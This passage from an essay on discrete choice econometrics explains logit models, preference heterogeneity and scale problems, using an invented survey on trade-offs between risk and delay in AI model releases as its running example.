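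The economist Daniel McFadden drew on Thurstone and Luce to build a model that researchers could estimate from data. He circulated it as a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), and published it in 1974. Statisticians already used similar formulas. According to the Nobel Prize website (2018), McFadden's innovation was to derive the model from an economic theory of how a population chooses. Psychologists had treated choice as inherently random, whereas McFadden assumed that each person's choice is determinate and that the randomness reflects what the analyst does not know. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) notes that the two interpretations are formally equivalent because one person who draws a new utility function for every choice produces the same probabilities as a population whose members have different but fixed utility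 functions.

McFadden soon applied the method to the California Division of Highways. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1976) used the agency's choices of freeway routes to infer the weights it behaved as if it were using. AI regulators don't yet have a comparable record of decisions.

### From utility to probability

For any option $j$, write

$$U_j = V_j + e_j$$

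$V_j$ is the part of utility that the analyst can calculate from the attributes. The error $e_j$ is everything else that affects the choice, such as distrust of a company, a guess about something the profile leaves out, or a moment's inattention. A respondent who compares A with B picks B if $V_B + e_B > V_A + e_A$, which is the same as

$$e_A < e_B + V_B - V_A.$$

The analyst cannot see the errors, so they can only calculate the probability of each choice. Analysts usually assume that each error is drawn independently from the type I extreme-value distribution, for which the chance of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. Its curve resembles the normal curve but has a longer right tail.

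Suppose B's error happens to be $t$. The respondent then picks B if A's error is below $t + V_B - V_A$, and the formula for the distribution gives the chance of that. The density of $t$ is $\exp(-t)\exp(-\exp(-t))$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible values of $t$ gives

$$P(B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp(-t)\,\exp\!\left(-\exp(-t)\left[1 + \exp(V_A - V_B)\right]\right)dt.$$

Substituting $s = \exp(-t)$ turns this into a standard integral:

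$$P(B) = \int_0^\infty \exp\!\left(-s\left[1 + \exp(V_A - V_B)\right]\right)ds = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(V_A - V_B)} = \frac{\exp(V_B)}{\exp(V_A) + \exp(V_B)}.$$

This is the logit formula. Heckman extends it to longer lists with a convenient property of these errors: the highest of several utilities with independent extreme-value errors also has an extreme-value distribution. The analyst can therefore treat all of B's rivals as one, and the general formula is

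$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(V_j)}{\sum_k \exp(V_k)}.$$

Luce's rule leads to the same formula, with $\exp(V_j)$ as the score. McFadden reports that the extreme-value distribution is the only distribution of independent, identically distributed errors that satisfies this rule.

Now suppose that the agency's survey produced the following coefficients, which are as invented as the study itself:

$$V = -0.20 \times \text{risk per 1,000} - 0.05 \times \text{months of delay} + 0.60 \text{ if independently tested} + 0.30 \text{ if vetted access} + 0.10 \times \text{hours saved}$$

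Risk, delay and time saved each have a single coefficient for their whole range, so there are five coefficients here instead of the eight counted in the design. The table compares two releases.

| Attribute | Release A | Adds to $V$ | Release B | Adds to $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a severe attack | 5 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.2 |
| Delay | none | 0 | 6 months | −0.3 |
| Testing | developer only | 0 | independent | +0.6 |
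| Access | general | 0 | general | 0 |
| Time saved | 3 hours | +0.3 | 3 hours | +0.3 |
| Total | | −0.7 | | 0.4 |

The difference in utility is 1.1, so the probability of choosing B is $1/(1 + \exp(-1.1)) = 0.75$. With normal errors of the same variance it would be 0.73, so the choice between these error distributions makes little difference here.

The analyst estimates the coefficients from the answers, usually by maximum likelihood. A computer tries a set of coefficients, calculates the probability of each answer that respondents gave, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. With the coefficients above, an answer of B adds $\ln 0.75 = -0.29$ to the total and an answer of A adds $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$. The computer then adjusts the coefficients until the total over all answers is as high as possible.

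### Trade-offs between criteria

A single coefficient is hard to interpret because its unit is arbitrary. The formula above fixes the variance of each error at $\pi^2/6$, the value TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives for a scale parameter of one. If people answered less consistently, all the coefficients would shrink together, which complicates comparisons between groups.

Dividing one coefficient by another removes this unit. The result is the marginal rate of substitution, or how much of one attribute a person would give up for one unit of another. Cutting the risk by 1 in 1,000 raises $V$ by 0.20, and each month of delay lowers it by 0.05. The delay that exactly cancels the gain is

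$$\frac{0.20}{0.05} = 4 \text{ months}.$$

If release A had a risk of 4 in 1,000 and a four-month delay, its $V$ would still be −0.7. The same calculation gives the delay respondents would accept for other attributes: $0.60/0.05 = 12$ months for independent testing, 6 months for vetted access and 2 months for each hour saved per week. If respondents accepted that the risk figure already reflected all testing, they would accept the 12-month delay for independent testing itself, apart from any reduction in risk.

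A ratio can be much less precise than its two coefficients suggest. Suppose the survey only narrows the delay coefficient to between −0.03 and −0.07. Even if the analyst knew the risk coefficient exactly, the four-month estimate could then be anywhere from about three to about seven months. The ratio becomes less precise as the delay coefficient gets closer to zero, which is another reason to include long delays in the survey.

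### Stable preferences

The formula applies the same coefficients to a person's first answer and to her eighth, and an agency that uses the results a year later assumes they still hold. Many respondents will never have considered delaying an AI release, and some will form their views during the survey. News could also change their preferences. A survey in the week OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra might have found a stronger aversion to risk than one a month earlier.

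Theorists disagree about how much stability to expect. In *The New Science of Pleasure*, McFadden (2013) describes the traditional theory of consistent consumers as empirically successful, but adds that evidence from cognitive psychology and other fields now challenges it. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) warns that utilities can depend on the number of options, and on how many sets of options a person sees and in what order, so analysts should be careful about applying utilities from one context to another.

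The obvious test is to repeat a task, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons does in his survey on child protection software. But some people may switch even if their preferences are stable. Suppose each person has a 0.75 chance of choosing B. If they draw new errors every time, as in Thurstone's interpretation, the chance of giving the same answer twice is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, so more than a third of respondents will switch. If the errors instead stand for fixed differences between people, as in McFadden's, nobody should switch, even though both interpretations give the same result for a single choice. Most surveys probably involve a mix of the two kinds of error.

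A drift in one direction is a clearer sign of instability. The analyst can put the tasks in random order, estimate the coefficients separately from the first four and the last four, and compare the ratios. If people accept two months of delay per 1-in-1,000 cut in risk at first and six by the end, an average of four months describes neither their early nor their late choices. It might help to treat the first few tasks as practice, or to give people more time and information before they begin. The agency could also question some respondents again after a few weeks, although a serious AI incident in the meantime would give them good reason to change their minds.

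### Additive and linear utility

The equation for $V$ adds the attributes' contributions, so the effect of one attribute never depends on the level of another. This is often implausible for a release decision. A person may resent a long delay to a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack, but welcome the same delay when the chance is 10 in 1,000.

The analyst can allow for this with an interaction, an extra term that multiplies two attributes. If the term is $+0.005 \times \text{risk} \times \text{delay}$, each month of delay lowers utility by 0.045 at a risk of 1 in 1,000, by 0.025 at 5 in 1,000, and not at all at 10 in 1,000. The rate of exchange between risk and delay therefore changes too. Starting from an immediate release, a cut in risk from 2 to 1 in 1,000 would be worth about four and a half months of delay, and a cut from 5 to 4 in 1,000 nearly seven. If an interaction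 like this exists and the analyst leaves it out, the resulting average rate may be wrong for the most dangerous models, where the decision matters most. However, the design must allow the interaction to be estimated, and the selection of 36 profiles does not.

Linearity is a separate assumption that each added month of delay matters as much as any other month, and each added 1-in-1,000 of risk as much as any other 1-in-1,000. Linearity in risk has some justification, because someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should mind a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Real people may still care more about eliminating the last bit of risk. Linearity in delay has no similar justification. A business might easily wait six months for a new model but lose customers if it has to wait twelve.

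To test linearity, the analyst estimates a separate coefficient for every level and checks whether these eight coefficients fit the answers better than the linear model's five. With three extra coefficients, the improvement is significant at the 5% level if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 7.8. Suppose the new estimates show that the first six months of delay lower utility by 0.10 and the next six by 0.50. The total is still 0.60, but the trade-off of four months is wrong for almost every starting delay. For a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, a person would accept about seven months of delay if she started from none, but only 2.4 more months if she started from six.

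Even a line that fits well should not be extended far beyond the levels in the survey. Under the original equation, release B would lose its advantage over A once its delay reached 28 months. But respondents saw no delay longer than 12 months, so their answers contain no information about delays between 12 and 28 months.

### Refusal to trade

If utility is a sum, a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for any loss on another. Some people do not choose this way. A respondent may always choose the release with the lower risk and consider the other attributes only when the risks are equal. No number of hours saved would justify a higher chance of a severe attack to her, and there is no finite limit on the months of delay she would accept to reduce that chance.

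A few such people can noticeably change the estimates. Suppose 80% of respondents have the coefficients above and 20% never accept a higher risk. They all choose between an immediate release with a risk of 5 in 1,000 and a release with a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a 12-month delay, with everything else equal. The people who trade choose the safer release with probability 0.55. Including those who refuse raises its share to 0.64. An analyst who assumes that everyone trades, and who takes the delay coefficient of −0.05 from pairs with equal risk, would estimate a risk coefficient of about −0.29 from this share. The estimated trade-off would be almost six months of delay per 1-in-1,000 reduction in risk, although 80% of the sample would accept up to four months and the other 20% would accept any delay.

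The usual check is to count respondents who chose the better level of the same attribute in every task. This count includes too many people. If an ordinary respondent has a 70% chance of choosing the safer release in each of eight tasks, about 6% of them will choose it every time. The count also includes people who would trade for more than the survey offered. The survey can add a follow-up task that offers a much larger benefit for a very small increase in risk, and an open question about respondents' reasons. One respondent might answer that no company has the right to impose such a risk on others, and another that the benefits were too small.

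Dropping respondents who refuse to make trade-offs would be a mistake, because the agency may need to know about their objection. It makes more sense to report their share separately and calculate the trade-offs for the rest. The analyst can also build a cut-off into the model, so that releases above a given risk have no appeal for some respondents. Evidence that some people have such a cut-off does not establish whether it should become a hard limit in policy.

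### Attention to every attribute

The estimates also assume that respondents read all five rows of the table. Some may ignore one or more rows, often to make the task easier, which is called attribute non-attendance. Someone who never looked at the delay will have the same delay coefficient of zero as someone who read it and didn't care, so a zero coefficient doesn't by itself show indifference.

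If half the respondents ignore the delay row and each month lowers utility by 0.10 for the other half, the pooled coefficient will be close to −0.05. With a risk coefficient of −0.20 per 1-in-1,000 increase in risk for everyone, the analyst will report that people accept roughly four months of delay for each 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, when those who considered both attributes would accept two. The agency would then overestimate the public's patience. Respondents who refuse any increase in risk push the estimate in the same direction, so an analyst who finds a surprisingly long acceptable delay should check for both behaviors.

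Researchers can ask respondents afterwards which attributes they ignored, but the answers are not fully reliable. A respondent who says she ignored the delay may only have given it little weight, and setting her coefficient to zero would then introduce a new error. Researchers can instead infer non-attendance from the choices, using a statistical model that sorts respondents into groups and fixes some coefficients at zero in each. This avoids relying on respondents' memories, but the model has difficulty distinguishing a group that ignores an attribute from one that cares about it only slightly.

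Randomizing the order of the rows between respondents gives cleaner evidence, because the analyst can compare those who saw delay at the top with those who saw it at the bottom. A preference should not depend on the row, so a clearly larger coefficient on delay when it is at the top suggests that respondents stopped reading before they reached the lower rows. The analyst can then simplify the questionnaire by using fewer attributes or holding some constant within each task.

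### Independent errors and near-copies

Luce's rule about odds has become known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the logit model it follows from the formula, because the sum in the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp(V_A - V_B).$$

No third option appears on the right-hand side. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that this is wrong when options are similar. McFadden gives the example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. If half of a group prefers the pony to one bicycle, adding the second bicycle should leave the pony's share at half and split the other half between the bicycles.

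The same thing happens with AI releases. Add a release B′ that has the same attributes as B and differs only in its product name. Its $V$ is also 0.4, so the logit formula gives A a share of

$$\frac{\exp(-0.7)}{\exp(-0.7) + 2\exp(0.4)} = 0.14,$$

down from 0.25, while B and B′ get 0.43 each. But A's supporters have no reason to move. They preferred a fast release to B and a new name does not make B any faster. A more sensible forecast would leave A at 0.25 and give the two copies 0.375 each. With five copies of B on the list, A's predicted share would fall to 0.06. A ministry that compared one fast release with five slightly different cautious ones could produce an apparent consensus for caution, or for speed if it listed them the other way round.

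A's share can fall for good reason. Betancourt points out that a second bus can reasonably win over car drivers if it shortens waiting times. Similarly, a second cautious release could attract some of A's supporters if, for instance, a tester they trusted more had approved it. The problem is that the logit model predicts the same fall whether or not the new option offers anything new.

This happens because the formula assumes that the errors for B and B′ are independent, when they are in fact correlated. Anything the analyst has not measured about B, such as a respondent's general sympathy for cautious companies, also applies to B′. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the resulting restriction "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

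Surveys with only two options per task avoid this problem. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* explains that a two-option logit can never violate the rule, because any unobserved element the options share cancels in the comparison. Adding an option to release neither brings the problem back, because A and B are both releases and a person who distrusts AI companies will tend to dislike both. If "neither" has a $V$ of 0, the shares are 0.17 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.33 for neither. If B then becomes unavailable, the logit formula assigns two-thirds of its supporters to "neither" and one-third to A, because "neither" already had about twice A's share. In reality, B's supporters may mostly want some release, and would then choose A because it is the only one left.

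Hausman and McFadden devised a test for the independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1984. The analyst estimates the coefficients from all the answers, then again from only the answers that fall within a smaller set of options. If the assumption holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically. In the release survey, this means checking whether the coefficients change after removing the "neither" answers.

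If they do change, nested logit is a common remedy. The analyst puts similar options into a group, or nest, and lets their errors be correlated within it. One can picture a person who first decides between a fast and a cautious release, and then between the cautious ones. With B and B′ in one nest, Heckman's formula for A's share becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{\exp(V_A)}{\exp(V_A) + 2^{\,1-\sigma}\exp(V_B)}$$

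where $\sigma$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the errors of the two copies are related. At $\sigma = 0$ this is the ordinary logit, with a share of 0.14 for A. The share rises to 0.19 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.24 at $\sigma = 0.9$, and approaches 0.25 as the copies become perfect substitutes. The analyst estimates $\sigma$ along with the coefficients.

The analyst still has to choose the nests, which is difficult because releases can resemble each other in several ways. One release might share its long delay with a second release and its level of access with a third. The probit model that Wise and Hausman proposed is more flexible because it uses normal errors and allows any of them to be correlated. In the 1970s, it was impractical with more than about four options because the integrals were too hard to compute. Computers can now approximate these integrals with random draws, so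 the main drawback of a flexible model is the amount of data it needs.

One person's answers may also not be independent of each other. A respondent's distrust of the developer will affect all eight of her answers, so they contain less information than eight answers from different people. If the analyst treats them as independent, the margins of error will be too small. Clustering the standard errors by respondent corrects for this, and models that let the coefficients differ between people address it more directly.

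### Choosing to avoid regret

Random-regret models reject a more basic part of the theory, the idea that a person scores each option on its own. They assume that she compares every option with the others, attribute by attribute, and picks the one that she expects to regret least. For option $i$, the calculable part of regret is

$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_m \ln\!\left(1 + \exp\!\left[\beta_m (x_{jm} - x_{im})\right]\right)$$

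where $x_{im}$ is the level of attribute $m$ in option $i$ and $\beta_m$ is that attribute's coefficient. The logit formula then uses $-R_i$ in place of $V_i$. Because of the logarithm, falling far behind a rival on one attribute adds more regret than being equally far ahead on another takes away.

The regret model favours compromises. Consider three otherwise identical releases with risks of 7, 4 and 1 in 1,000 and delays of 0, 12 and 24 months. With the coefficients from the example, each has a $V$ of −1.4, so the ordinary logit gives each a third of the choices. With the same coefficients, the regret model gives 39% to the middle release and 30% to each of the others. Though the middle release is not the best on either attribute, it is never far behind. The regret model seems a plausible description of an official who expects blame for an attack as well as for a needless delay.

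With only two options, though, the two theories predict the same choices. For any number $z$, $\ln(1 + \exp z) - \ln(1 + \exp(-z)) = z$, so the difference in regret between A and B equals their difference in utility, and B again gets 0.75. To find out which theory fits better, the agency would need tasks with at least three releases. It could, for example, estimate both models on most of the answers and compare how well they predict the rest. If the regret model fit better, the agency could no longer quote four months of delay per 1-in-1,000 cut in risk as a fixed rate, because the rate would depend on which other releases were on the list.

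## Comparing preference weights between people and groups

The agency's figure of four months of delay for each 1-in-1,000 cut in risk comes from a single set of coefficients for the whole sample. But members of the public may disagree with one another, and the agency may also want to know whether its own officials would accept the same trade. The basic logit model doesn't show the disagreement, and it can make officials and the public appear to differ when they don't.

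### One average for everyone

With $N$ respondents who each complete $T$ tasks, maximum likelihood picks the coefficients $\beta$ that maximise

$$LL(\beta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P_{nt}(\beta)$$

where $P_{nt}(\beta)$ is the logit probability of the option that person $n$ chose in task $t$. For the ordinary logit this function has a single peak, so the computer reaches the same estimates wherever it starts. The standard errors depend on how steeply the function falls on either side of the peak. If it hardly falls when the delay coefficient moves from −0.05 to −0.07, the answers say little about which value is right.

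The formula uses the same $\beta$ for everyone. Suppose 60% of respondents dislike delay, with a coefficient of −0.15 per month, while 40% welcome it, with a coefficient of +0.10, because they want AI to slow down. The average is −0.05, and a single logit fitted to all the answers would give a coefficient slightly nearer to zero. With a risk coefficient of −0.20 for everybody, the agency would again report a trade-off of roughly four months of delay for each 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, although no respondent has that preference. The 60% would accept only 1.3 months, and the 40% would accept any delay even without a lower risk.

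Researchers have many ways to model such differences, three of which are especially common. *Accounting for Preference Heterogeneity in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, by a special interest group of ISPOR, notes that there is little guidance on which method to use.

### Mixed logit

In a mixed logit, each person has her own coefficients, and the analyst assumes that these follow some distribution across the population, such as a normal curve. The probability of one person's whole series of answers is then an average over that distribution:

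$$P_n = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{nt}(\beta)\, f(\beta \mid \Omega)\, d\beta$$

Here $\Omega$ stands for the means, spreads and correlations of the coefficients. The integral has no exact solution, so the computer draws several hundred sets of coefficients from the assumed distribution, calculates the probability of the person's eight answers under each set, and averages the results. It repeats this for every respondent and adjusts $\Omega$ until the total log-likelihood stops rising. The model needs several answers per person because a single answer does little to show whether someone has unusual preferences or merely made an unusual choice.

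The output is an estimated distribution for each coefficient. In the example, the delay coefficient would have a mean of about −0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the agency can already see that people disagree about whether delay is good or bad. However, a normal curve with these values puts only 34% of people above zero, when 40% actually welcome delay. The curve also peaks at −0.05, although nobody in the example has that coefficient.

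This matters because analysts rarely try anything other than a normal distribution. Buckell, Wreford and colleagues (2025), in *A Break from the Norm?*, found that 736 of the 746 distributions in the mixed logits they reviewed from 2022 were normal, and that almost half of the papers in their review did not report which distributions they used. They then refitted a survey of 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters with different shapes. The average respondent needed a discount of $5.90 to accept menthol instead of tobacco flavour under normal distributions, and $12.78 under one of the most flexible shapes. But the predicted share of choices going to cigarettes stayed between 47% and 51% whatever the shape. An agency that only wants to forecast how many people would choose a given release can therefore worry less about the distribution than one that wants to quote a trade-off.

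A normal distribution also has no limits, so it gives some people implausible preferences. If the risk coefficient has a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the model implies that 16% of the public would prefer a higher risk of attack. A log-normal distribution prevents this by forcing everyone's coefficient to have the same sign. It would suit the coefficient for attack risk but not the one for delay. Even a sign that seems obvious may be wrong for some people. Buckell and colleagues point out that some hardened smokers may see a less harmful product as a mark of weakness.

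### Latent classes

A latent-class model replaces the smooth distribution with a small number of types. Everyone in class $c$ has the same coefficients $\beta_c$, and the class makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the population:

$$P_n = \sum_{c} \pi_c \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{nt}(\beta_c)$$

The analyst supplies the respondents' answers and the number of classes. The computer estimates each class's coefficients and size, and the probability that each respondent belongs to it. With two classes, this model fits the invented public exactly. When two releases differ only in a 12-month delay, people who dislike delay pick the later release 14% of the time, and people who welcome delay pick it 77% of the time. If a respondent picks the later release once, the probability that she belongs to the class that welcomes delay rises from 40% to 78%. If she picks it in three such tasks, the probability rises to 99%.

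People rarely fall into such distinct types, and the number of classes is partly a matter of judgement. Adding a class never worsens the fit to the existing answers, so analysts use measures of fit that penalise additional coefficients, but different measures can give different numbers of classes. Naming a class "cautious citizens", for example, can also lead analysts to treat it as a real group when it may consist mostly of people who answered without reading the questions.

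Small samples make these problems worse. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A* divided 57 German patients into classes, and its authors attribute the high standard errors to the small numbers. They add that most such studies have more than 300 respondents. A survey of 60 AI regulators would have the same problem, because dividing them into three equal classes would leave only 20 people in each.

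### Hierarchical Bayes

Hierarchical Bayes usually assumes, like mixed logit, that individual coefficients follow a distribution across the group, but it is designed to estimate each person's coefficients. The analyst supplies the respondents' answers, the shape of the distribution and a prior, which is a starting belief about the group's mean and spread. The computer draws plausible coefficients for each person, given that person's answers and the current guess about the group, then draws a new guess about the group, given everyone's coefficients. It repeats both steps thousands of times. The average of a person's draws is the estimate for that person, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimate is.

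Eight answers say little about one person, so the method borrows from the rest of the group. For a single coefficient, her estimate is roughly

$$\text{group mean} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2} \times (\text{her own estimate} - \text{group mean})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the group and $s$ is the standard error of the estimate from her answers alone. Suppose that her eight answers suggest a delay coefficient of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.12, in a group with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Her estimate is halfway between the two, at −0.15. If she had answered only two tasks, the standard error would be about 0.24 and her estimate would be −0.09, much closer to the group's mean than to her own answers.

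Borrowing reduces random error on average, but it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the mean. This is a serious problem if the agency puts 1,000 members of the public and 30 regulators into one model with a single group mean. The public will almost entirely determine that mean, so the regulators' estimates will move towards the public's and the two groups will look more alike than they are. The analyst can avoid this by letting the mean depend on the respondent's group. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* proposes a Bayesian method of this kind, which uses a respondent's characteristics to help explain her coefficients. But with only 30 regulators, the prior will still affect the result, so the analyst should check whether a different reasonable prior changes it.

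### Why coefficients from two groups are not comparable

Suppose the agency avoids all these problems, fits a separate model to each group, and finds that every coefficient is twice as large for regulators as for the public. The figures below are invented, and releases A and B are the same as before.

| | Public | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for risk, per 1 in 1,000 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
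| Coefficient for delay, per month | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Coefficient for independent testing | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Probability of choosing B over A | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Delay accepted for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk | 4 months | 4 months |

Regulators' estimated weights on risk, delay, testing and everything else are all twice the other group's, so the two groups would make exactly the same trades. The larger weight on risk therefore doesn't show that regulators care twice as much about risk. The difference in utility between the releases is 2.2 for regulators and 1.1 for the other group, so regulators choose B more reliably. They may have read the questions more carefully or thought about such choices before.

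The explanation lies in scale, the size of the coefficients relative to the random part of utility. Write $\alpha$ for the scale and $\beta$ for the underlying preferences. The probability of choosing B is then

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-\alpha\beta^{\top}(x_B - x_A)\right]}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ list the attributes of the two releases. Doubling $\alpha$ has the same effect as doubling every element of $\beta$, so no set of answers can distinguish the two. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, stress that analysts who claim to set the scale to 1 are really estimating the product $\alpha\beta$. Within one group this does no harm, because the scale cancels in every trade-off. Between groups it makes a direct comparison of coefficients meaningless unless both groups have the same scale. The warning is still topical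 in health economics, where *Taste or Scale?* (2026) argues that differences in consistency can produce what look like differences in preference between subgroups.

### Testing for a difference in preferences

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that separates the two explanations at the level of groups. It works because a difference in scale changes all the coefficients in the same proportion. Suppose the agency has surveyed 500 members of the public and 80 regulators, and the model has five coefficients.

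The analyst first fits a separate model to each group, with five coefficients each. Say the log-likelihoods are −2,310 for the public and −340 for the regulators, for a total of −2,650. The analyst then fits both groups jointly, with one shared set of five coefficients and one extra number that multiplies them all for the regulators. If the joint model's log-likelihood is −2,653, it is 3 lower than the total for the separate models, and the test statistic is twice that difference, or 6. The joint model has four fewer parameters, so the statistic would have to exceed 9.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The data are therefore compatible with the two groups having the same preferences and differing only in scale.

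The analyst next fixes the multiplier at 1. If the log-likelihood falls to −2,661, twice the further loss is 16, well above the threshold of 3.8 for one parameter, and the analyst concludes that the groups differ in consistency. If the first step had found a significant loss, the analyst would have concluded that the groups' preferences differ. The second step would then be pointless, because the groups would have no common set of preferences against which to compare their scales.

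*Patient preferences do matter*, a study of breast cancer patients in six European countries, used a related model with a separate scale for each country. Ireland's scale differed significantly from that of Poland, the reference country, but the other four countries' scales did not. A researcher who compared the raw Irish and Polish coefficients could therefore have mistaken a difference in how consistently patients chose for a difference in their preferences.

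A non-significant test result may only mean that 80 regulators are too few to reveal a real difference. The simple version of the test also wrongly treats each person's eight answers as independent. And as Hess and Rose warn, an apparent difference in scale between groups can come from disagreement within one of them. If half the regulators strongly favour caution and half strongly favour speed, their preferences partly cancel and the group can look as though it answered at random. Repeating a task helps distinguish disagreement from random answering, since people with opposing preferences will still tend to give the same answer the second time.

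### Scale differences between individuals

Some researchers have tried to estimate a separate scale for every respondent. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* addresses the argument that much of the apparent variation in preferences is variation in consistency. It combines an individual scale with individual coefficients and compares this model with simpler ones on ten data sets.

Hess and Rose reject this reading of such models. If one respondent is twice as consistent as another with the same preferences, all her coefficients are twice as large, so across the sample a large coefficient on one attribute goes with large coefficients on the others. A mixed logit that lets the coefficients correlate already captures this pattern. Adding an individual scale may improve the fit, but only because it makes the combined distribution more flexible. The analyst still cannot tell how much of the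 variation comes from scale. I find no good answer to this objection in the models themselves, as one would expect, because only the product of scale and preference weight appears in the formula.

Models that assume uncorrelated coefficients do not allow for a shared scale, so they are likely to exaggerate how much people differ in the trade-offs they would accept. Latent-class models do not easily solve this problem. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, sorted 413 British adults into two classes by preference and two by consistency, but reported only a limited ability to characterise either kind of difference.

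For *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, Rutten-van Mölken, Karimi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,122 patients, informal carers, professionals, payers and policymakers in eight European countries about care for people with several chronic illnesses. In Austria, Germany and Spain, professionals gave less weight than patients to physical functioning and more weight to care that fits the individual. Greater consistency in one group's answers could not alone explain this pattern, because it would move both coefficients in the same direction. However, the study's model gives each respondent a separate scale but assumes that members of a group share the same relative preferences, so it may have treated some disagreement within groups as inconsistency.

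### Estimating trade-offs directly

The agency can compare groups by the trades they would accept, since scale cancels in a ratio. *Using discrete choice experiments (DCEs) to compare social and personal preferences* (Wickramasekera, 2025) compared two British samples this way, one answering from a personal perspective and the other from a social one. The samples did not differ significantly in willingness to pay for physical health, mental health, loneliness or neighbourhood safety. In a survey of regulators, an official may similarly answer as a private citizen or on behalf of her agency.

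In a mixed logit, though, the ratio can be very unstable. If the delay coefficient is normally distributed with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.12, some simulated people will have a coefficient very close to zero. With a risk coefficient of −0.20, a person at −0.001 would accept 200 months of delay for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, and a person at +0.001 would accept −200 months. The ratio has no finite mean, so a few such people can determine the simulated average, and a new set of random draws can give a completely different one.

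Estimation in willingness-to-pay space avoids the division by making the trade-offs themselves the parameters. The example's equation becomes

$$V = 0.05 \times \left(-\text{delay} - 4 \times \text{risk} + 12 \text{ if tested} + 6 \text{ if vetted} + 2 \times \text{hours}\right)$$

with delay in months and risk per 1,000. The numbers inside the brackets are months of delay, and the analyst chooses a distribution for each of them directly. If regulators are twice as consistent as the public, only the number outside the brackets changes, from 0.05 to 0.10.

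The method requires that everyone dislikes whatever serves as the price. This is reasonable for money but not for delay, which 40% of the invented public welcome. The agency would do better to use risk as the price:

$$V = 0.20 \times \left(-\text{risk} - 0.25 \times \text{delay} + 3 \text{ if tested} + 1.5 \text{ if vetted} + 0.5 \times \text{hours}\right)$$

On average, a month of delay is now as bad as an extra risk of 0.25 in 1,000. The delay term has the opposite sign for someone who welcomes delay, which causes no difficulty. But the estimated trade-offs will still be imprecise if respondents barely react to the risk figures.

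### Relative importance scores

Many studies summarise their results as percentages of "relative importance". *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening* describes the usual calculation, which divides the difference in utility between an attribute's best and worst levels by the sum of these differences over all attributes. Scale cancels here too, so the percentages seem convenient for comparing groups.

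But importance scores depend on the levels the designer chose. In the example, risk runs from 1 to 10 in 1,000, so its range in utility is $9 \times 0.20 = 1.80$. The ranges for the other attributes are 0.60 for delay, 0.60 for testing, 0.30 for access and 0.40 for time saved. Risk therefore has an importance of $1.80/3.70$, or 49%. The table shows what happens if the designer picks a different top level for risk and every coefficient stays the same.

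| Attribute | Risk from 1 to 5 in 1,000 | Risk from 1 to 10 in 1,000 | Risk from 1 to 20 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a severe attack | 30% | 49% | 67% |
| Delay | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| Independent testing | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| Vetted access | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| Time saved | 15% | 11% | 7% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Risk's share of the total rises from less than a third to two-thirds, although people's preferences are unchanged and the trade-off is still four months. The claim that "safety matters three times as much as speed" would be true only of the middle column. The number of levels may also matter. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* cites research in which attributes with more levels appeared more important.

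The European study of integrated care may be an example. Cost came last or second to last in every country, even among payers and policymakers, and stakeholder representatives told the researchers that this did not match real decisions. Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues suggest that payers may think cost should not count for much in health. Another possible explanation is that cost varied by only about 20% on either side of the average, while physical functioning ranged from severely limited to hardly limited. Cost would probably have scored higher if its range had been wider.

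Importance scores are still useful if the ranges match the options that decision-makers face, and researchers can at least compare scores between groups that saw the same levels. Any report of these scores should give the range next to the percentage.

### Safeguards and accuracy in children's social care

Bogiatzis-Gibbons's British survey on child protection software would use several of these methods to measure how much accuracy people would give up for procedural safeguards, a question close to that of AI releases. The safeguards are public information about how the tool works, an explanation of its reasoning in each child's case, and the role it plays in the social worker's decision. Only the plan is available, in the registry entry *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025). The entry gives fieldwork dates of 21 July to 31 August 2025, but it was last updated on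 23 July and lists no results, data or paper.

The plan expresses willingness to pay as the number of additional missed at-risk children people would accept in return for something else they value. In an invented example, the coefficients are 0.60 for clear public information and 0.15 for each at-risk child the tool prevents social workers from missing, so people would accept four more missed children per 100 referrals in return for the information. An average of four could mean that everyone would accept four, or that half the public would accept none and the other half eight. Bogiatzis-Gibbons chose mixed logit to distinguish between these cases. He also plans to test whether the trade-off depends on trust, including trust in social workers' competence, motivation and resources.

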